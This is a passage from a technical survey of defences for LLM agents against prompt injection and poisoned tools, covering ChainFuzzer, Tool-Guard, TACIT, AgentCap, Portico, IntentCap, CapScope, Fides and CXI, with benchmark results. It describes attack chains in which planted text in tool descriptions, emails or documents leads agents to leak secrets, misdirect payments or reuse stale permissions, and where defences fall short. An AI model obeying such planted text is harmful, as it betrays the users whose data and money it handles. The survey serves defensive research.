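4. It inserts a harmful test value into the user's request or into outside content, and checks whether the dangerous operation takes effect. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer varies the form of the value.

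Wu and colleagues ran ChainFuzzer on 20 popular open-source applications with a total of 998 tools, using GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. ChainFuzzer found 2,388 candidate chains, got agents to follow 2,213 of them, and confirmed 365 flaws in 19 applications. Of these, 302 (83%) required more than one tool. When the researchers switched off the search for chains, ChainFuzzer found only the other 63.

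The harmful value came from the user in 225 cases and from outside content in 140. The cases involving the user's own input resemble Hardy's compiler if the agent runs on a company's server, where the user has no right to run commands. On the user's own computer, many of these cases would matter much less, because the user could run the command without the agent.

The 140 cases involving outside content depend on the user's request, which an attacker who controls a web page usually can't choose. ChainFuzzer wrote its own requests to fit each chain, and in a sample of 200 chains its first drafts led the agent through the intended calls in only 27% of runs. A confirmed flaw therefore shows that a chain can do harm, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

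ChainFuzzer also misses a good deal. The five dangerous operations don't include making a payment, or reading a private file and emailing it to a stranger. Wu and colleagues assume that the tools are not malicious, so the ticker helper is outside the program's scope. ChainFuzzer can also miss a flaw if the test environment blocks network access or lacks a credential. The researchers checked 200 chains by hand and found 183 correct, but this measures false alarms, not how many real chains the search missed.

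One recommended defense is to restrict what dangerous tools accept, for instance by replacing free-form commands with a fixed template and validated arguments. This blocks many chains of tool calls regardless of who wrote the harmful value, but it would also prevent the agent from running arbitrary patches it finds online.

### Vetting tools

Trail of Bits advises users to connect only to trusted servers, read every description and scan for suspicious ones. This can catch crude attacks. But Li and colleagues found that popular, legitimate tools also use emphatic commands in their descriptions. Shi and colleagues note that many references from one tool to another are harmless, such as an instruction to verify a user's identity before a transfer. A scanner strict enough to reject the ticker helper would therefore also reject useful tools.

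A tool's description also reveals little about its code. *ToolGuardian* (2026) cites research in which malicious tools were hard to distinguish from benign ones by their descriptions alone. One tool in the experiments in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) correctly performs its stated function, which the task requires, but also secretly runs commands whose output the model never sees. MCP servers can label their tools as read-only or destructive, as a Model Context Protocol (2026) post explains, but a malicious server can supply a false label. *ToolGuardian* therefore vets tools and also checks each call in the context of the task.

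### Pinning descriptions

A tool can change after it passes review. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that MCP has no way to pin a description to a version, and *MCP-38* (2026) reported in March that clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. LangChain tools can have the same problem, because some load their descriptions from a remote server when the agent starts. A reviewer who reads only the published code would not see the text the model receives.

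The usual proposal is to store a fingerprint of the approved description and require new approval if it changes. This stops a developer from quietly replacing a harmless description with a malicious one, if the fingerprint covers the text the model receives. It doesn't help if the description was malicious from the start, and it doesn't cover the tool's code, which can change on the developer's server while the description stays the same. For example, the ticker helper could return correct tickers for months and then start returning wrong ones.

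### Isolating tools

Running each tool in a separate process stops it from reading another tool's memory or files, but the model can still carry data between tools. Shi and colleagues' defence, Tool-Guard, therefore separates the tool descriptions. Before each call, a language model checks whether the call fits the user's task and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results. This checker does not see the descriptions, so a poisoned one cannot influence it directly. If a call fails the check, Tool-Guard moves that tool into a second group and has the model plan again for each group separately. A poisoned description in one group then cannot affect how the model uses a payment tool in the other.

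With Tool-Guard, attacks on three older models succeeded in 0.4% to 1.5% of cases on average, and in about 2% when the researchers optimised the descriptions to defeat it. The agent took about 3.7 times as long to finish a task. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the separate groups, attacks remained just as rare, but the agent completed 56% of its tasks instead of 72% when nobody was attacking. The checks thus provided most of the security, and the separate groups mainly let the agent keep working after a check had failed.

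The ticker helper would probably pass both checks, because looking up a ticker fits the task and the net worth appears in the user's request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends isolating data flows as well as servers, so that a secret obtained through one tool does not automatically become an argument to another. One way to do this is to label data and restrict where it may go. In a test of this defense on one model in *A2M* (2026), the agent still called the hostile tool more than 80% of the time, but the success rates of three kinds of attack fell to between 11% and 23%.

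A rule of this kind could keep the user's net worth from the ticker helper, but it could not show whether the helper returned the right ticker. Checking that would require an independent list of tickers, and an agent with such a list would not need the helper.

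## Object-capability designs: TACIT and run-time capabilities

With capabilities, Hardy's compiler would have received the name of a file together with the right to write to it. An agent learns many of the names it uses from text, such as an account number in an email or a file name on a web page. The text carries no right to use the account or file, so the agent acts with rights it already has, as the compiler did.

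Replacing an agent's general login with a few specific capabilities limits the damage planted text can do, since the agent can't use a capability it lacks. But planted text can still make an agent with several capabilities use the wrong one, because the model reads the user's request and the planted text as one sequence.

*DelegateGuard* gives a short proof of this limit for software that checks each action against the agent's permissions but ignores the content of what the agent sends. If such software lets the agent post a harmless comment on a public code review, it must also allow a comment that contains a secret, because the two differ only in content. In 45 runs with planted instructions, DelegateGuard's own checks reduced leaks from 38 to 9, and all nine occurred through public review comments. In a related test, a filter that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped every leak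 but also blocked four of five legitimate messages.

Capabilities therefore don't solve the problem for language models by themselves. They help to the extent that they leave the agent few wrong choices.

### How TACIT checks an agent's code

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes short programs instead of calling tools one at a time. Their system, TACIT, is an MCP server that accepts Scala 3 programs and runs only those that pass the compiler's checks.

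A capability in TACIT is an ordinary program value, such as an open file or a network connection. The agent's code can't forge one and has no other way to affect the outside world. An experimental Scala feature called capture checking adds to the type of each value a *capture set*, which lists the capabilities that the value may use:

$$T^{\{c_1, \dots, c_n\}}$$

Here $T$ is the ordinary type, such as text or a function, and $c_1$ to $c_n$ are the capabilities. For example, a function that writes text to the file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. It takes text, returns no useful value, and may use `f`. A function with an empty capture set is *pure*. It can compute a result from its input, but it can't write to a file or send a message. The compiler works out the capture sets from the code and rejects any program that uses a capability its type does not declare.

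TACIT relies on pure functions to protect secrets. When the agent reads a file from a confidential directory, it receives the text inside a wrapper called `Classified` and cannot take the text out. It can only pass a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the text and wraps the result again.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent has obtained a wrapped summary of a confidential contract and the user asks how long it is. The compiler accepts this line:

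```scala
val length = summary.map(_.length)
```

The function counts characters and uses no capability. If the agent then prints `length`, the user sees the number in the terminal, while the agent receives only `Classified(****)`.

The compiler rejected the following code, which an agent wrote during the experiments to print a secret key:

```scala
githubKey.map { key =>
  println(s"GitHub API Key: $key")
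}
```

Printing uses an output capability, which the compiler named `x$1`, so the function has the type `String ->{x$1} Unit`. The `map` method requires `String -> Unit`. The compiler reported the mismatch, and none of the code ran.

Capture sets also limit how long a capability lasts. The agent can open a directory for the duration of one block of code. If the block tries to return an open file, or a function that would open one later, the compiler rejects the program because the returned value's capture set includes a capability that does not exist outside the block.

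### Trusted and untrusted parts

Odersky and colleagues trust the Scala compiler, TACIT's library of capabilities, and the software that runs the checked code. They do not trust the cloud-hosted model that drives the agent, the code it writes, or anything it reads. They assume the model might cooperate fully with an attacker.

An agent's task often requires understanding a confidential document, which a simple function can't do. TACIT therefore lets the agent send wrapped text to a second language model, which runs locally and returns a wrapped answer. This model is also trusted. Like the quarantined models in some other designs, it has no tools. It must not retain information from one request to the next, but the type system can't verify this.

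The compiler checks the agent's code in a "safe mode" that bans features such as unchecked type casts, which could erase a value's capture set. Library code sometimes needs those features, for instance to cache earlier results. Its programmer can mark such code `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then assumes it is safe. An error in that code could break the guarantee without warning.

The type system can't prevent some leaks. If the agent starts an external program, the compiler can't check what that program does, and TACIT can only restrict which programs the agent may start. The agent could also reveal a secret one bit at a time by making a calculation run longer for some values than for others. Machine-checked proofs show that the underlying type system is sound, but Odersky and colleagues say safe mode would need a further proof.

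### TACIT's security and utility

Odersky and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 on a software project with a directory of API keys and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with each of 10 planted instructions, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user tried to extract secrets, either by asking directly or by posing as someone with authority. The researchers ran every trial with and without the wrapper and counted a leak if secret content appeared in the agent's output.

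| Model | Trials | Leaks with the wrapper | Leaks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with planted instructions | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 with hostile requests | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with planted instructions | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 with hostile requests | 0 | 8 |

No leaks occurred with the wrapper, as expected from a design in which the agent never receives the secret text. This suggests that the implementation has no obvious hole. The test provides less evidence about planted instructions, because they caused only 3 leaks in 240 trials even without the wrapper.

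The wrapper did not make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks with it and 83.3% without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's lower score without the wrapper may come from the test setup, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about a planted instruction.

Agents also performed about as well writing Scala as making ordinary tool calls. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala. At most 8% of the programs in these tests needed another attempt after a compiler error. The customer-service tools returned unwrapped data, so this comparison measures the effect of writing Scala but not the effect of keeping data secret. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax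 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems.

The researchers also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants instructions in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tasks. In 1,926 trials, one attack succeeded. Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's utility comparable to that of CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks data while a program runs, but some results differ widely between the two. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%. The comparison includes no unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how much either defence reduces utility.

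In the one successful attack, the user asked the agent to book a hotel, and a planted review of that hotel recommended a different one. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the review to the user. Odersky and colleagues attribute this result to the benchmark, which counts any mention of the other hotel as a successful attack. Their explanation seems fair, since the user was allowed to read the reviews.

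### Harm within the agent's capabilities

TACIT does not stop planted text from influencing the agent. Odersky and colleagues argue that the influence can do real harm only if it sends private data to an unauthorized place or triggers something beyond the agent's capabilities. Their argument leaves out the payout to the wrong bank account, which an agent with a payment capability could make without revealing a secret or exceeding its permissions.

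The customer-service tool that cancels airline reservations has the same gap. It takes the reservation ID as ordinary text, so the compiler can check that the agent supplied text but not that the reservation belongs to the current customer. To prevent the wrong cancellation, the harness (the set of tools and data that the agent's code can use) would have to offer something narrower, such as a tool that can cancel only the current customer's reservations. This is the same remedy as removing the hotel argument from the hotel-management tool.

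The trusted local model has a similar weakness. A confidential contract could contain text that leads the model to write a misleading summary. The summary would stay wrapped and nothing would leak, but the user would read it and might act on it. Odersky and colleagues list correctness of results among the problems they do not try to solve.

Much of TACIT's protection therefore depends on the harness, and each agent needs its own. The reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the tools for each customer-service domain took a few hundred more. That isn't much code, but someone has to decide what each tool should allow.

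*LACUNA*, a follow-up from the same research group, derives part of the agent's harness from the surrounding program. The compiler checks the model's code at the place where it will run, and the code can use only the variables and tools visible there. A programmer can thus give the agent fewer permissions by calling it from a function where fewer variables and tools are visible. The compiler also accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns a result of the wrong type. The compiler rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. This prevents partial updates caused by type errors, but not those caused by a tool that fails at run time.

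### Permissions issued for each call

Most agents call a tool by name and supply its arguments as text, rather than writing Scala, and several recent systems attach permissions to those calls while the agent runs. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) state in *Authority Is Not a String* that CapScope, their system of this kind, is not an object-capability system. The model still refers to a file by its name, and separate software checks whether the agent may use it.

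Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, go further and issue a signed permission, or token, for each call:

1. The model proposes a call and declares its purpose, which it picks from a fixed list.
2. A policy engine checks whether the policy allows the tool for that purpose. It also checks the source of sensitive arguments, and whether the agent has already taken any required earlier step. It refuses if the new permission would complete a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send messages out.
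3. If every check passes, the engine signs a token for this agent, action, resource, purpose and session. The token expires after a set time and covers a set number of calls. In the paper's banking example, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment.
4. A gateway in front of the tool verifies the token and forwards the call.

Leaking a token bound to a session is less dangerous than leaking a classical capability, which works for whoever holds it. An agent in another session can't use a copied token, because the gateway also checks who is presenting it.

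An agent can delegate a token to a helper in the same session, but only if the helper's permission is no broader. If the original token has action $a$, resource $r$, call budget $b$, expiry time $e$ and remaining delegation depth $d$, the helper's token must satisfy

$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d$$

The last condition ends the chain after a fixed number of steps. The gateway checks every token in the chain and rejects the helper's token if any of them has been revoked. The rule prevents permissions from growing, but it can't narrow a permission for a whole folder to one for a single file, because the resource has to stay the same. DelegateGuard allows this kind of narrowing, since a helper may receive any subset of its parent's destinations and types of data.

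AgentCap revokes permissions automatically when an agent behaves suspiciously. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. A refused call or other anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. AgentCap revokes the agent's write permission after two anomalies and all its permissions after three.

These settings penalize an honest mistake heavily. In the banking example, an agent starts with a score of 0.8, the minimum for sending money. One refused call lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal results before it can send money again. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao varied the settings and found that the one legitimate request in each trial still went through, but a trial with only one such request would not show how often ordinary mistakes lock an agent out.

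### AgentCap's results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks, AgentDojo with 949 attacked tasks and InjecAgent with 1,054. The last column shows the drop in tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Benchmark | Model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Drop in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
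| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o aimed only to change what the agent wrote to the user, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used arguments that the policy did not protect, or values from a source that nobody had labelled as untrusted. In separate tests with several agents, AgentCap blocked all nine attempts to expand a delegated permission or reuse it in another session.

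The researchers wrote each policy from the benchmark's tools and task descriptions and froze it before testing. They wrote no rules to match particular attacks, but they knew which tasks the agents would perform, an advantage that a company deploying a general assistant wouldn't have. They ran each test once and left testing against attackers who adapt to the defence to future work.

It is also unclear how much of the protection comes from the tokens. Unlike Hardy's customer, the model supplies only a name, and the policy engine then supplies a matching right, so a token to pay an attacker would be valid if the engine issued it. In the banking example, the engine prevents this by checking where the recipient's account number came from. The benchmark results don't separate the effect of that check from the effect of the rest of the system.

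### Permissions that outlive their task

A permission that is appropriate when an agent receives it can become dangerous later. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies coding agents that need a file for one step of a task but keep access until the whole task ends. If the agent reads planted text after that step, the text could lead it to misuse the access it still has.

In the paper's main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its tests. Partway through, it has to edit a second file, which the task's written contract allows on request. Santos-Grueiro's system, Portico, checks the request against the contract and gives the agent a temporary handle for the file. When the tests pass, Portico removes the handle from the model's options and rejects any further attempt to use it. The model still has the file's name but can't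 open the file with the name alone.

A permission ends only after a trusted event, such as a test that Portico itself started, a signal from the workflow software, or a decision by an authenticated person. It stays in force if the model merely writes that it has finished. Once a permission has expired, the model can't restore it by asking again unless a new trusted event justifies it.

To isolate the effect of expiry, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In one test, both versions completed all ten tasks. Afterwards, Portico refused all ten attempts to read the file again, while the other version allowed them all. In six further cases, the agent tried to write to a file with an old handle, and Portico blocked every write while the other version allowed them all. The pattern was the same when a live model,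 Qwen3-Coder 30B, received a planted instruction to reuse its old permission.

These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system that never withdraws permissions will accept old ones. They confirm that Portico's expiry works, but because the tests deliberately reuse old permissions, they don't measure how often real agents misuse them.

Agents finished fewer tasks with Portico. In a larger set of coding tasks, they completed 161 of 185 runs with Portico and 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools. They completed only 21% with a version of Portico that never granted extra permissions, so temporary grants recovered most of the lost work. In tests on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks with Portico and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some of the failures happened because a permission expired while the agent still needed it and the contract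 gave no way to renew it.

Portico recorded no forbidden actions in its main tests, but the same contracts defined both what Portico blocked and what the scoring program counted as forbidden. If a contract allows too much, Portico permits the excess actions and the scoring program does not count them as failures. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

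### Whether a model may write permissions

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues against letting a language model write the policy for each application or the contract for each task, though this could save a lot of work. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate takes its rules only from the operator. If a model wrote the rules for its own calls, the paper argues, the check "would be circular", because the text that corrupted the call could also corrupt the rule. The paper extends the ban to rules that come from any model's output, even those written in advance.

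Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) present IntentCap in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*. In this system, a model drafts short-lived permissions, each for a particular action, and a fixed program decides whether to accept each one. Zheng et al. assume that planted text may have completely taken over the drafting model.

IntentCap's checker lets the model request less than the user authorized, but not more, by restricting where each part of a permission may come from. The four possible sources are the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tool's definition, and data the agent encounters while working. Suppose a user selects two PDFs and asks the agent to extract their tables and report the result as an issue in a named GitHub repository. The PDFs may supply text for the issue, but only the user may supply the repository. If text in a PDF leads the model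 to draft a permission for a different repository, the checker rejects it because the user's request doesn't name that repository.

This answers the charge of circularity, because the draft has no effect until the checker has compared it with something the model didn't write. Both sides agree that a model must not be the source of its own authority. They still disagree because their other assumptions differ.

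Mellafe Zuvic assumes that the operator can list the acceptable values before a conversation begins and keep them fixed until it ends. This works well for a merchant with one verified bank account, but less well for the GitHub task, where the right repository depends on today's request. If the operator's list contains every repository the user ever works on, planted text can still redirect the issue from one to another. The ban on rules written in advance makes more sense given another assumption, that someone may have tampered with the model itself. Such a model could write a bad rule without reading any planted text.

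Zheng and colleagues assume that the software labels every source correctly and that the user's choices arrive in a structured form, such as selected files and named destinations, but people often type a sentence or paste in a document instead. IntentCap's prototype doesn't let text of unclear origin supply any part of a permission that confers authority. This is safe but will block some legitimate requests.

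The evidence for IntentCap is still preliminary. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted nothing unsafe. When they treated all four sources as one trusted source, it accepted 94% of the events it should have refused, so separating the sources clearly matters. But the replay used recorded events with labels already attached. The researchers have not yet measured how often attacks succeed against a working agent, or tested attackers who try to get text labelled as the user's.

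CapScope falls between the two. A model drafts the permissions for a whole task from only the user's request and the names of the project's files. CapScope then fixes this draft as an upper limit before any agent reads a file. When the main agent delegates work, each helper gets only some of these permissions. The helper that runs the tests, for example, can't edit source code, so text planted in the test output can't make it do so.

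Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small programming repairs with the model qwen3.5-flash. They planted instructions in five kinds of places and ran each setup 75 times. The unwanted action occurred in 47 runs with no restrictions, 33 with one set of permissions shared by all the agents, and 3 with CapScope. As with CapScope, a model drafted the shared permissions before reading any planted text, so most of the improvement came from dividing permissions among the agents. The agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 72 without restrictions, and runs with CapScope took more than twice as long on average. In two of the seven failures with CapScope, the model's draft had left out permission to edit the file that needed repair.

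The three successful attacks partly support Mellafe Zuvic's warning. Bouras and colleagues explain that such attacks succeed when a helper has broader permissions than its job requires, or when planted text influences which permissions the main agent requests for a helper. In the second case, the attacker's text helps determine the permissions, although the frozen ceiling limits them.

| System | Who writes the permissions | What has to be true |
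|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | The operator, without any model output | The operator knows the acceptable values in advance |
| CapScope | A model that has seen only the request and file names | The draft is reasonable and the file names are harmless |
| IntentCap | A model that may have read planted text | The labels on the sources are correct |

IntentCap does no better than ScopeGate with the invoice from a new supplier. It rejects the account number because the number comes from a document, and documents are not allowed to determine where money goes. If the user copies the number into the request, IntentCap can accept it, even though copying the number doesn't make it more reliable.

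## Taint tracking: the Fides planner

IntentCap can refuse a payment destination that comes from a document only if it has a record of where the value came from. Taint tracking can provide this record by labeling data by origin or secrecy and carrying the labels through every computation that uses the data. In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one memory location to the next. It can't follow a value through a language model this way, because the model computes each output from its whole input.

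In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) adapted taint tracking to agents. Fides, the system they built at Microsoft, is a *planner*, the part of an agent that takes each new message and decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. Costa and colleagues trust the user, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions, but assume that an attacker can alter the data that tools fetch from untrusted sources.

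### Labels and how they combine

Each piece of data in Fides carries two labels. The *integrity* label is trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), depending on whether an outsider could have written the data. The *confidentiality* label records who may read the data, using either a public/secret flag or a list of permitted readers.

Anything computed from several inputs takes the most restrictive combination of their labels. For integrity, this means that one untrusted input makes the result untrusted:

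$$T \sqcup U = U$$

For confidentiality, only people who may read every input may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has written to Alex but may not see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

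$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

The agent therefore can't send Marco a reply without asking Alex. Nobody has attacked anything here, and the rule still prevents a leak.

Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One permits a call with real consequences only if both the decision to make it and its arguments are trusted. The other permits a call that sends data out only if every recipient may read the data. The second policy limits where the data can go, but it doesn't stop planted text from triggering a message.

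### A payment that the software refuses

Suppose a user asks an agent to check the inbox for anything urgent and then pay this month's $900 rent to the landlord's saved account.

1. The request comes from the user, so it is trusted. The model's context contains only this request and the developer's instructions, so the context is trusted too.
2. The model asks to read the inbox. The software permits this and returns an email from a stranger, which carries the label $U$.
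3. The email joins the context. Since $T \sqcup U = U$, the whole context is now untrusted.
4. The model requests the rent payment. Its output could depend on anything in the context, so the call and its arguments inherit the label $U$. The policy requires $T$, and the software refuses.

As with ScopeGate, the refusal doesn't depend on how persuasive the email was. But the software would also refuse if the email were harmless, even though the amount and the account came straight from the user. It can't determine which parts of the context influenced the model, so it treats them all as if they had. As Odersky and colleagues note about CaMeL, labels on individual values are lost once the values enter the model's conversation. A single label for the whole context avoids this problem, but one untrusted result then blocks every consequential action for the rest of the run, which is called over-tainting.

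Some researchers try to identify the messages that influenced a response and regenerate it from those messages alone, which can justify a less restrictive label. Fides could use such a method, but Costa and colleagues left it out for simplicity.

### Variables that the planner's model does not read

Fides instead keeps untrusted text out of the context. When part of a tool's result carries a more restrictive label than the context, Fides stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. In the rent example, the model would see a name such as `#read_emails_0` in place of the email. The context would stay trusted, and the payment would go through.

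The model can still use text that it can't see. To forward the email, it writes the variable's name in its call to the messaging tool, and the software replaces the name with the text just before the call runs. The text keeps its own label, so a policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message body.

The user also wanted to know whether anything was urgent, which requires reading the email. Fides does this with a *quarantined model*, a separate model call with no access to tools. It reads the variable, answers the planner's question, and stores the answer in another untrusted variable. Simon Willison proposed this split in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern.

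Sometimes the planner needs the answer itself to choose the next step. Costa and colleagues' example is a user who asks the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. Fides can force the quarantined model to answer only yes or no. It adds the answer's type to the label, and orders the types by how much information they can carry:

$$\text{yes/no} \sqsubseteq \text{choice from a list} \sqsubseteq \text{free text}$$

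A policy can then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer influence a consequential action while barring untrusted free text. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting's details into a variable, and the planner passes the variable to the calendar tool without reading its contents.

An attacker keeps some influence under this design. A planted instruction could make the quarantined model answer yes instead of no, or return an empty summary. In the calendar example, the stranger also chooses the time and the guests. That may be acceptable for a meeting, but not for the account number on an invoice. A policy that also requires trusted arguments would refuse a forged invoice, but like ScopeGate, it would also refuse a genuine one from a new supplier.

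The planner can also choose to read a variable in full. The context then becomes untrusted, as it would have without Fides.

### What the proof covers

Costa and colleagues prove that taint tracking can enforce a property called *explicit secrecy*. Take any sequence of calls that an agent makes, and let $g$ be the combined effect of those calls on stored data. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two possible starting states that contain the same public data but may contain different secrets, written $d_1 =_L d_2$. Explicit secrecy requires that

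$$d_1 =_L d_2 \implies g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

If the calls stay the same, changing a secret can't change anything public. This rules out copying a secret into a public message. The method can also enforce integrity policies, and safety rules that software can check from the actions so far.

Explicit secrecy does not cover secrets that affect which calls the agent makes. If an agent reads a medical result and books a specialist only when the result is positive, anyone who can see the bookings can infer the result, even though no call copied it. The property also does not cover side channels such as the timing of calls or the size of network packets.

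A stronger property, *non-interference*, would cover the choice of calls. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for agents because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after reading a secret. Their proof also assumes a deterministic model and takes the labels as given, so it doesn't cover secrets mislabelled as public.

### Security and utility on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Odersky and colleagues also used. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks across four simulated environments, and it scores separately whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attack succeeded. Costa and colleagues used an attack in which the planted text refers to the agent's own tools. They compared Fides with a basic planner that puts every tool result directly into the context.

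The table shows their results with GPT-4o, averaged over five runs. The last four columns give the percentage of user tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic | Yes | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides | No | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
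| Fides | Yes | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hidden variables alone prevented most attacks, and the policy checks prevented the rest. These counts exclude cases that the researchers reviewed by hand and judged not to be real attacks. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against Fides with policy checks, but the researchers rejected all three. One reason they gave for such corrections is that the benchmark counts some attempts as successes even when the policy blocked the call.

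With this model, the checks halved the basic planner's average completion rate across the four environments, from 84% to 42%. Fides completed 50% of tasks with checks, recovering about a fifth of the loss. A simpler planner that hid untrusted results and had no way to read them completed 46%, so the quarantined model added only about four points. Costa and colleagues argue that some of the simpler planner's successes were lucky guesses, or tasks in which doing nothing counted as correct.

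A stronger model used the variables better. With o1, Fides completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the basic planner with checks grew from 8 to 16 points. Banking and Slack tasks are harder for any planner of this kind because in more than 40% of them, the right action depends on what the agent reads. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

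The test favoured the defence in some ways. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, which a company deploying an agent could not do. The policies did not check tool arguments, so the results don't show how Fides would handle a forged account number that reaches a payment tool through a variable. The tested version also lacked the restricted answer formats, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

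AgentDojo has since become less useful for measuring security. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) omits it from the evaluation because frontier models resist its planted instructions without any defence.

### Checking arguments instead of the whole context

Giving the whole context one label causes over-tainting. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proposes judging each argument by its own source and role. For example, a web page may supply the body of an email but not its recipient. Fides can make this distinction for values stored in variables, but a value that the model writes itself gets the context's label.

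*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. One used Fides's labels and refused consequential calls from an untrusted context. The other checked whether the user had requested the action's effect and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source. Every agent in the comparison also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

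| Policy | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Label for the whole context | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Source of each argument | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The two policies gave similar protection, but agents completed almost twice as many tasks with the argument-based policy. The label policy ran without hidden variables, so this difference measures over-tainting rather than the performance of Fides as a whole. The argument-based policy would allow the rent payment even after the agent had read the stranger's email, because the user had requested the payment and named the account. However, it needs a detailed rule for each action, while the label policy needs little more than a list of the consequential actions.

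### Context-to-Execution Integrity

In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026), who also wrote Portico, takes the argument-based approach further with a system called CXI. Its main examples are coding agents that read text from outsiders, such as bug reports and automated test logs. An agent can properly use a test log to learn which file failed, but the log's contents shouldn't determine which database tool it uses or whether a change is marked as approved.

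CXI's policy classifies every field of every consequential tool call. Fields such as the tool, the target, the recipient and the approval status are *protected*, and untrusted text can supply them only through a *typed release*, in which trusted code checks a value and permits it in one named field only. For example, the code may confirm that a path from the log lies inside the repository, then let that path fill the field for the file to edit. The agent can also quote the log in a comment, but the quotation counts as untrusted again if another agent later acts on it.

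An edit can be unsafe even if its path is valid, so for content such as code changes, commands and database queries, CXI authorizes the exact effect. For a code change, trusted software works out how the edit would change a particular version of the repository and authorizes only that difference. The call also needs a permission, which the software uses up before running it, so planted text can't simply cause the agent to repeat an approved action. CXI ties all these approvals to one record of the action, and the call fails if anything in the action changes after approval.

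CXI tries to track influence as well as copied text. A tool's name may come from a trusted list, but CXI treats the choice as untrusted if the log led the model to pick it. With an open-weight model, the software can generate each protected field separately, using only the inputs that the policy allows for that field. With a hosted model, CXI can't inspect or restrict the internal computation, so it uses one model call to read the untrusted text and output narrow facts, and another to fill the protected fields without access to the text. Fides uses a quarantined model in a similar way.

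Fides and CXI differ mainly in what they check. Fides is designed to keep the planner's context clean, and it compares labels with a policy. CXI is built on the assumption that the model will propose bad actions, so just before execution it checks the fields, the effect and the permission to make the call. Fides's labels alone wouldn't show what a code change does or whether the agent had already made the same call.

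Santos-Grueiro ran CXI on 400 coding episodes with simulated repositories, and it executed no action that broke its policy. The agents safely completed the task in 231 episodes. In 73 others the software could not parse the model's output, in 61 it did not authorize the effect, and in 35 it ran the action but the task still failed. In another test, four open-weight models proposed 240 free-form actions. These included 45 with an unauthorized field and 16 unauthorized calls, all of which CXI blocked.

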